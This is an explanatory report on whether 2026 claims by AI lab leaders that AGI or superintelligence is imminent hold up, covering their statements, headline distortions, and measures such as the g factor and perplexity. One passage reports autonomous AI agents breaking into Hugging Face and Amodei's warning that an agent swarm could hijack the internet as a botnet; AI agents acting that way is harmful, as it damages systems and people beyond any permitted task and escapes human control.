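# Are AI labs' claims that general intelligence or superintelligence is months away credible?

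## What exactly are the labs claiming?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. People disagree about which tasks count, whom the AI must match and how well it must perform. Several of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), have made AGI a stated goal. Some of their leaders now also talk about superintelligence, which would come after AGI and be far more capable than the best people at nearly all mental tasks.

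Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, presented his greeting as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him more fully. He imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created: "I think it might be about this model." When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology site The New Stack reported that exchange, and Siegler (2026) quotes it at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The body of OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions AGI only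 in the names of tests.

Three more terms recur in these claims. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems; Brockman boasted of Astra's score on one, ARC-AGI-3. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. The singularity is an older and vaguer idea. According to a University of Sydney article, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined it in 1993 as the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and begins improving itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that it has no agreed, measurable threshold.

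### Who said what, and when

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips trained Astra, replied on X to OpenAI's announcement. Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) includes the full post, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* gives its date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke on a podcast episode that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026) covered it the next day.

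Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote a blog post on 12 September, and Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave a television interview the next day. Ma (2026) covered the two together in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded xAI, posted on X on 22 November. Giella (2026) reported both posts in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

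Lockwood's online notes on superintelligence forecasts contain two older entries: an estimate by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a quotation from an interview Altman gave to TIME in late August.

| Speaker | Date | Words | What the speaker predicts | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" | AGI is arriving, perhaps with Astra | Now | Information Age |
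| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 6 September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | AGI exists | Now | Times of Oman |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 26 August 2026 | OpenAI is "not quite yet" there | An internal system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Lockwood, quoting TIME |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 or earlier | AGI will "start to emerge" | The beginnings of AGI | 2030 to 2035 | Lockwood |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 6 December 2026 | "we are on the eve of the singularity" | AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it | No date | Stanciuc |
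| Alexandr Wang, Meta | 22 November 2026 | Superintelligence is arriving soon (a paraphrase) | Superintelligence, with the human response over the next year mattering greatly | "Soon" | Giella |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | 22 November 2026 | "we will be using a lot of SI" | SpaceX will use superintelligence ("SI") | "In the future" | Giella |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September 2026 | "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | AI agents could hijack computers on a huge scale | 6 to 12 months | Ma |
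| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI | 13 September 2026 | "quite scary" | The capabilities of AI systems | Six months to a year | Ma |

The labs make at least four different claims: that AGI is here, that AGI is months away, that superintelligence is one to three years away, and that something alarming will happen within months. People tend to combine these into "the labs say it's months away", but evidence for one claim may not support another.

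**AGI is here.** Only Brockman and Huang said that AGI already exists, and only Huang said so without a hedge. Huang sells chips to frontier labs rather than running one, and in his post he went directly from AGI to the 400,000 processors coming online next. He had also declared AGI in March, basing the claim on popular AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and then in August told investors that the milestone was senseless, according to TechSpot. It is hard to find a consistent position in these statements, and harder still to treat them as a measurement of AI progress.

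**AGI is months away.** Only Altman has made this claim, and he made it before Astra came out. TIME reported him as saying that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Outsiders cannot test an internal system, and the standard is whatever Altman would call AGI, a term he has since dismissed as an "irrelevant marketing term". He could be sincere, and right by his own standard, without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

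In the same interview, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put progress at "80% of the way" to AGI. Within the same ten days or so, the company's chief executive said it was not quite there, and its president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. All three presumably knew much the same things about Astra, so they were probably using different definitions of AGI. Chen's percentage also depends on a scale that nobody has published.

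**Superintelligence is one to three years away.** Most of the statements that give a timeframe came before the autumn. Earlier in 2026, Altman told a summit in India that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years (*Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), and Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", his preferred term, was much less than five years off. The autumn statements are more dramatic and less specific. Wang says superintelligence is coming soon. Musk's remark was an aside about a SpaceX landing that had not used AI, and it commits him to almost nothing. Altman gave no date for the singularity and told his interviewers that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, which someone might well say whether they expected superintelligence by 2028 or simply didn't know when it would arrive.

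Altman's "on the eve" is a small retreat from his earlier essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which said that "the takeoff has started". A week before the podcast, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which treats superintelligence as something that is still ahead and that people could decide to limit. They wrote that they would rather never build it than lose control of it, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they named no first threshold. Wang likewise denies that the path to superintelligence is inevitable. These forecasts therefore depend on whether companies choose to hold back.

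**Something alarming will happen within months.** According to the headline of Ma's Fortune article, Amodei and Coxon agree that "Something terrifying could happen in a matter of months". But the phrase "quite scary" is from Coxon, who no longer works at either lab, and he was describing what AI systems would be able to do in six months to a year. He did not predict a particular event in that time, and he gave no date for AGI.

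Amodei made a narrower, conditional prediction, and he put a date only on AI's capacity for cyberattack. Over the summer, hundreds of autonomous AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that he worried a similar swarm could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the same post, he said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to improve AI.

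Of the seven current leaders, only Amodei literally says "months", and he is talking about a botnet. Coxon, a former staff member, also uses the word. None of the eight is quoted here as saying that AGI or superintelligence is "months away". Altman's end-of-year forecast comes closest, since he made it four months before the end of the year.

### Headlines and words

Fortune's headline departs furthest from the text under it, but others do too. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) turned "not unreasonable to feel" into a statement that AGI is here, and the page's summary line has Brockman saying that Astra qualifies as AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributed to the company itself the view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. These reports exaggerated the claim but didn't invent it, since Axios also reported that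 Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, which is stronger than any of his quoted remarks. They left out his hedge and the fact that he had sidestepped the question of a formal declaration.

Something similar happened in December. According to the summary line on Sanders's article in Newsweek, Altman said that the world is on the cusp of developing an artificial superintelligence. Altman used the word "singularity" and set no deadline, and much of what he said next was about slowing down. He said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted common limits on how fast and how far it could go.

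Some strong headlines are fair, however. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) quotes Huang exactly, so any overstatement is his own.

### How general, and how good

Part of the trouble is that "AGI" combines generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can take on, with level, meaning how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, illustrates the difference with two older technologies. A pocket calculator has a superhuman level but almost no generality, because it does arithmetic far better than any person and can do nothing else. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems that led to today's chatbots, were general but low in level, since they would attempt almost anything a user could put into words but were barely articulate.

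If generality is enough, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models met this standard because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Ben Goertzel, who took up the term AGI when the idea was unfashionable, always expected machines to surpass people and calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, wants a system that learns well from far less text than today's models need. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the system is conscious.

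Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one is asking how broad its abilities are and the other whether it outperforms humans. The distinction also matters for Amodei's warning, since a swarm that seizes computers across the internet would have to be very good at hacking but not very general. The swarm he warns could appear in 6 to 12 months and AGI could each arrive without the other.

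### The labs' own definitions

In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This usefully ties AGI to something concrete, paid work, but it also leaves a lot open. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also objected that the definition leaves out care, ethical judgement and other things people are good at that markets may price badly.

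OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This description leaves out the economic and autonomy criteria, which removes most of what anyone could check. Johnson responded by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". His wording has varied. In January 2025 he described AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". In a 2026 essay he wrote that powerful AI would be technologically capable of doing "most or all jobs", but that it might take one to five years to spread through white-collar work. Lockwood treats powerful AI as Anthropic's name for superintelligence. Read literally, though, "almost all humans" is a lower bar than "the best people", so the term falls between AGI and superintelligence.

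In April 2026, OpenAI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest people even when those people have help from AI, according to Tiwari's summary, *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (2026). Under that definition, the standard for superintelligence rises whenever people's AI tools improve.

An imagined example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company builds an AI that can keep accounts, draft contracts, write software and answer customers for weeks without supervision, doing each a little better than the average employee in that job. Outside office work, it does poorly. It can't design an experiment or learn a new board game after a few rounds, and it fails at some puzzles that an eight-year-old finds easy. Assume, for illustration, that the work it can do accounts for 60% of the country's wages and 45% of its workers.

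This machine is AGI under OpenAI's charter if "most" work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. Whether it is "generally smarter than humans" can't be judged until someone specifies which humans and which tasks.

Under Amodei's January 2025 wording, the system easily meets the "almost all humans" part for accounting, since most people are not accountants and an average accountant already outperforms them, but it fails on "almost all things". It is also far from superintelligence in OpenAI's sense, because a good accountant using the system does better than the system alone.

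Suppose instead that the machine is better than any specialist at every subject, but only answers questions and never acts unless a person prompts it. It would have a strong claim to be generally smarter than humans, but it would not meet the charter's definition, which requires a system to be "highly autonomous".

Astra is neither of these machines. But Altman's "not quite yet" in August and Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" in September could both have been honest descriptions of the same model if they had different definitions in mind.

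## Can people and machines be placed on one scale of intelligence?

Mark Chen's estimate that OpenAI is "80% of the way" to AGI only makes sense if intelligence has a scale, with people somewhere on it and OpenAI's models a measurable distance below them. The phrase "generally smarter than humans" depends on the same scale, as does the plan Altman and Brockman published in November for limiting how far superintelligence gets ahead of people. Researchers have proposed several scales: a mathematical formula, a statistic from a century of IQ testing, and most recently a text-prediction score that OpenAI tracked privately for years. None of them reliably places people alongside models, although some comparisons between the two don't require a shared scale.

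### A formula with no people in it

In 2007 Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published *Universal Intelligence*, a definition meant to cover any agent at all, whether animal, person or program. They went through dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and settled on a common core, which is that an intelligent agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

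Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which takes the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. A maze or a game of chess would qualify, as would anything else a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in that environment: the total reward it can expect, from 0 to 1.
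- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.
- Σ (sigma) adds up the results over every computable environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's intelligence.

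Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation that samples short programs instead. The formula is still attractive as a definition because it doesn't depend on school subjects, jobs or an average adult. Nobody has to choose the tasks, since the sum includes all of them and weights them by program length. A person and a language model would each get a number, and the one with the larger number would count as more intelligent.

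The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, which is a problem for Legg and Hutter's formula. Chess takes a few bits to specify in a language with a built-in command for it, but thousands in a language without one. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, a fixed choice of computer or programming language for measuring length, and no mathematical rule determines which choice is right.

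For many purposes, the choice of reference machine matters little. A fixed-length translator can convert programs from one machine's language into another's, so an environment's complexity differs by at most a constant between the two machines. That constant is negligible when the objects being described are long. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, complexity appears in an exponent, and the simplest environments get most of the weight. A translator of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or roughly a million trillion trillion.

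In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, however unintelligent, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum. Such a machine can put nearly all the weight on one environment, which gives full reward as long as the agent behaves exactly as a chosen program would, and nothing after the first departure. The chosen program then scores very high, and an agent that tries anything else scores very low. On some machines, even AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter had designed to be as intelligent as possible, scores near the bottom. Leike and Hutter called the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

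One could reply that nobody would use such a contrived machine. That is true, but "use a natural machine" is advice rather than a definition, and people who disagree about which machine is natural may disagree about the ranking too. Contrived machines aren't even necessary for the problem to appear. Two tasks and an ordinary difference of opinion about their importance are enough:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
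|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Model | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.705 | 0.845 |

The person is more intelligent under the first set of weights, and the model is more intelligent under the second. The ranking reverses when task 1 has 60% of the weight. Suppose task 1 is running a small project for a month and task 2 is answering hard exam questions. No experiment can show whether task 1 should get 55% or 65% of the weight.

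How the scores are combined also affects the ranking, even though the scores in the table stay the same. Someone who cares about reliability might rank agents by their worst task instead of their average. The model then leads, 0.60 to 0.50, under either set of weights.

### The g factor in people

Psychologists used test scores to answer a similar question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. This pattern, rather than anyone's opinion about which test mattered more, gave him a reason to combine the scores. The g factor, short for general intelligence, is the statistical factor that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores.

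To extract it, a researcher gives the same set of tests to many people and rescales the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests and finds the weighted sum of the tests on which people differ the most, which statisticians call the first principal component. (Many psychologists use factor analysis, a closely related method.) The researcher also calculates the percentage of all the variation in scores that this sum captures.

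That percentage depends on how strongly the tests correlate with each other. If five tests all correlate at the same level r, the first component captures (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation. Unrelated tests give 20%, the minimum for five tests. A moderate correlation of 0.375 gives 50%, and perfect correlation gives 100%. In people, the first component usually captures 40 to 60%.

The g factor predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, but psychologists still argue about whether it corresponds to any single thing in the brain. The correlations between test scores that it summarizes would also appear if the tests drew on overlapping mixtures of many separate skills.

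### The g factor in models

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) ran this procedure on AI systems, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Developers don't report every benchmark for every model, so 58% of the cells in his table were empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science.

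For those 19 models the first component captured 90% of the variation, far above the human range. The percentage measures how consistently the members of a group rank across the tests, not how good they are, so the higher figure doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than people. For five bad models, each slightly better than the last on every test, the first component would capture nearly 100%.

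Something similar happened in the real data. AI improved at almost everything over the period when Krakauer's models came out, so the older models tend to score low on every test and the newer ones high. A psychologist who tested children aged 4 to 18 as one group would also get an inflated g factor, because the older children would beat the younger ones at every test. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share dropped from 90% to 77%. He cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. That figure is based on many more models than his and is much closer to the human one.

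Even the 66% figure may partly reflect how companies build models. Labs train on overlapping internet text and tune their models for well-known benchmarks, and both practices raise scores together. Ilić and Gignac concluded that benchmark results show general achievement, which stored knowledge can provide, and found little evidence that models can reason about unfamiliar problems.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to what happened when he split the models by release date, using four benchmarks and leaving out graduate-level science.

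| Release period | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Krakauer suggests that labs had been making models better at everything at once, while the new techniques brought more specific gains, mainly in hard mathematics and science. This is plausible, and it fits the common impression that recent models are brilliant at some tasks and clumsy at others.

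But the drop from 92% to 64% depends on how Krakauer grouped the models. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from only four. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer says that a sample of four can't confirm a second factor. When he instead added models one at a time to a single pool, the first component's share never fell below 90% and ended at 93.3%.

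Saturation may also explain the low correlations. Krakauer's own threshold for saturation is 90%, above which scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. By late 2024, top models were scoring above that threshold on several of these benchmarks. Differences of a point or two near the maximum are mostly noise, and noise lowers correlations.

A fall in the first component's share wouldn't count against the labs in any case. On all five benchmarks, that share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods while average performance rose from 59% to 80%, so the models improved a lot even as they became more uneven. Krakauer takes the growing unevenness as a sign that AI is not heading toward AGI in the psychologist's sense. Brockman and Altman use the term differently, and a system could outperform people at most paid work even if its abilities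 didn't rise and fall together.

### Why two g factors don't make one scale

Even if later studies confirm that models, like people, have a g factor, placing both on one scale would require measurement invariance. This means that a test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. Without it, the same score can mean different things for a person and a model.

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Among people, scores on tests A and B both equal 40 points plus 10 for each unit of general ability. Among models, test B follows the same rule, but scores on test A equal 70 points plus 10 per unit, perhaps because test A rewards memorized facts and every model was trained on text from across the internet. The two tests correlate perfectly within each group, so the first component captures 100% of the variation in each.

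By the human rule, a model that scores 80 on the first test and 50 on the second has 4 units of ability according to the first and 1 unit according to the second. No single number on the human scale describes it, even though each group has a perfect g factor of its own.

Real tests have the same weakness. Repeating a long string of digits is a decent indicator of mental ability in people because it strains their working memory, and someone who could recite 200 digits after one hearing would be a prodigy. A language model has the digits in front of it as text and can usually copy them, so the task reveals almost nothing about its other abilities.

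Researchers can test for invariance by giving people and models the same tests and checking whether ability relates to scores in the same way in both groups. Krakauer couldn't do this because his table includes no people. His general score runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, to 100 for o1-preview, with GPT-4 at 58. That score ranks GPT-4 among these models but can't be used to compare it with a person.

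The factor isn't perfectly stable among models either. Adding newer models barely changed its direction on four benchmarks, but on five, a single model, DeepSeek V3, turned it by 6.4 degrees. The mix of skills counted as "general" shifted slightly because that model had an unusual profile. If one new model can shift the scale among systems that share a basic design, it is doubtful that the scale can be extended to people.

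### Perplexity, OpenAI's candidate

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of scale, in a plan by Altman and Brockman. The first of its two principles is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require a lab to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. To measure progress, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Constantin reported that they described it as their "closest approximation of model IQ".

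Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give a model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" coming next. Do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ)

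perplexity = e^L

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token number i given all the tokens before it. L, called log-perplexity or loss, is the figure labs usually publish. If a model assigned "really" and "like" a probability of 0.5 each and "chocolate" 0.25, L would be 0.92 and the perplexity about 2.5. Loosely speaking, that is the uncertainty of a choice between two and a half equally likely options.

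Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had set out the case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict an enormous body of text, which labs call pretraining. If he is right, a model's skill at prediction is the best single guide to its underlying intelligence. He also published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5, which put the company at some commercial disadvantage by showing competitors where it stands.

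overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a news report in Chinese, adds the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The middle columns below follow from the formula.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
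| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (a projection) | About 2 | About 50% | Unknown |

A chatbot that could hold a conversation and a system that solves problems mathematicians had been stuck on differ by ten percentage points of accuracy at guessing the next token. This makes perplexity a sensitive measure, but the numbers have no obvious meaning on their own, and Pachocki could match them to abilities only after seeing what the models did. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale.

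### Where people would fall on OpenAI's scale

OpenAI calculates the scores in the table on a sample of its own internal code that it keeps out of training. The table gives scores only for models, and a limit "relative to people" would require a human score for comparison.

Researchers have studied people as predictors of text since 1951, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had volunteers guess passages of English letter by letter. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he estimated from their guesses that a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one.

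GPT-3.5's loss and the scores of Shannon's volunteers measure performance on different tasks. The volunteers guessed ordinary prose, while GPT-3.5 predicted software, which is full of repeated names and matching brackets. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 converts to 1.43 bits per token, or around 0.4 bits per character if a token averages three or four characters. That would put GPT-3.5 well ahead of the volunteers if the tasks were the same.

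*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger, Lawrence Chan and Euan McLean, compared people and language models directly at predicting ordinary web text. In one experiment, people guessed the next token. In the other, they judged the relative likelihood of two candidates, and the researchers estimated human perplexity from their answers. People did worse in both than even relatively small models, including Ada, one of the smallest versions of GPT-3.

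If this result measured intelligence, machines would have passed people in about 2020, with a system that struggled to write a coherent page. People are poor at predicting tokens because they almost never practice it and little in their lives depends on it. Perplexity fails measurement invariance. It tracks ability fairly well among models but gives an absurd result when used to compare models with people.

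OpenAI could still use another test to find the level at which models match people, then mark that level on the perplexity axis. But only that test would compare models with people, and the perplexity axis would just show the result.

### How well perplexity ranks models

Even among models, the score has a large gap because it covers only pretraining. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026) raised this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives one of Kaplan's examples: GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

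Ranking models by perplexity can also put them in the wrong order. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), by oaoage, reports that GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who has used both knows that something important improved in between, so a scale of intelligence that misses it is incomplete.

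Labs can't compare scores with each other either, because each measures loss on its own code and models split text into tokens differently. Kaplan published a curve for Anthropic's models, but only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the levels. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much progress the score doesn't capture. Among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability among the most advanced models (his range is 35 to 75%). Ivanov measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and he isn't sure the result applies to the leading labs' private models.

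The spacing of the scale is also hard to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. At the newer rate, a lab whose model has a loss of 0.76 would take five or six months to reach 0.68 to 0.70, the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.

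This is one of the few "months away" claims based on a number, but the number is a level of loss, and nobody knows what a model at that level can do. Equal reductions in loss needn't bring equal gains in intelligence, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't imply a sevenfold acceleration in intelligence. Text has some randomness that no predictor could remove, so loss can't fall below a certain floor. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is, and that near it a tiny improvement in loss could go with a huge gain in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

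Despite these objections, the proposal can still work as a safety measure, although the phrase "relative to people" has no measurement behind it. A lab that tracks its model's loss on its own fixed sample has an early warning of what a new model may do after further training. Raschka finds it fascinating that the score correlates with perceived real-world performance, since it measures only prediction. OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing, which a lab can investigate without deciding how intelligent a person is.

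### "Human-level" as a formal property

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) takes the more radical view that the whole search is misconceived. The paper argues that "human-level intelligence" doesn't name any property that a system could be proved to have or lack, and gives two reasons.

The first objection is that people vary widely in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools, and no standard list of tasks or method of combining abilities would turn them into a single reference point. Someone could answer this objection by specifying a set of tasks and a group, such as employed adults in Canada with an internet connection.

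The second reason, which would apply even if that problem were fixed, is that people are not general problem solvers in any formal sense. They are good at what their surroundings and upbringing prepared them for, such as reading a face or following a hint in conversation, and bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers. Matching them would show that a machine is suited to human circumstances, but not that it can solve problems in general. Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison.

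Switching to a definition that doesn't mention people, such as "can solve any problem", doesn't help. Taken literally, "any problem" includes problems that no computer program can solve, which Alan Turing showed to exist in 1936. If it means any problem on a restricted list, the definition depends on which problems are on the list.

Majumdar therefore defines AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and tools. One of the paper's measures is a system's average score over tasks drawn from the distribution, so the distribution plays the same role as the weights in the two-task example. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that doesn't specify these four things is undefined rather than false.

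The paper also shows that very small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. To illustrate, suppose the standard is an average of 90%, and a model gets everything right except for one kind of puzzle, which it always fails. If those puzzles make up 9% of the tasks, the model averages 91% and passes, but if they make up 11%, it averages 89% and fails.

That is a fair warning about headlines announcing that a system has crossed a line, but the problem is less serious than it sounds because every pass mark has it. A student who passes an exam by one point might have failed with slightly different questions, and most people don't conclude that passing exams is meaningless.

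Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. This too is true of software in general. No procedure can determine for every program whether it always sorts a list correctly, so engineers rely on testing. The theorem would matter if a lab claimed to have proved that its model was AGI, but Brockman claimed only that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun.

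### When a rough ordering is enough

The practical reply to Majumdar is that people often make sound comparisons without a formal scale. We can tell that the best chess programs are stronger than the world champion without a theory of chess ability, because the programs win. A precise scale matters when each side wins some of the contests, but almost any sensible scale gives the same order when one side wins nearly all of them.

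If a later model in the two-task example scores 0.97 and 0.99 against the person's 0.90 and 0.50, it does better on both tasks, including its weaker one. It therefore ranks higher however the tasks are weighted.

A model that beats the best people at "nearly all" kinds of task does not necessarily come out ahead overall. Suppose it wins by 0.20 on every kind of task but one, and loses by 0.50 on the exception. It still comes out ahead unless the exception carries more than 29% of the weight (0.20 divided by 0.70). Solving crossword puzzles would not deserve that much weight, but some people might reasonably give it to working unsupervised for months without going off course. Leike and Hutter's theorem still applies, since somebody could always choose weights that rank people above the model, but those weights would have to be stranger the fewer kinds of task the model lost.

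Brockman's welcome to the AGI era is harder to check than a claim of superintelligence would be, even though superintelligence sounds vaguer and more extravagant. Superintelligence means being far ahead of people at nearly all mental tasks, so people with quite different priorities should be able to agree on whether it has arrived. AGI falls in the range where people and models each do better on a large share of tasks, so the answer depends on how much weight each task is given.

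A ranking also doesn't measure how far apart people and models are. Even if everyone accepted Chen's view of which tasks matter, knowing who is ahead on each one wouldn't show whether models are 80% of the way to anything, so his figure would still be undefined. But a forecast can be meaningful without a universal scale. A lab could predict that by a certain date its system will beat experienced specialists at 95 of 100 named tasks under the same time limits, and outsiders could check whether it did. Checklists of human abilities are a step in that direction because they compare one ability at a time.

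## Can AGI be defined as a checklist of human abilities?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known checklist. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's most persistent critics.

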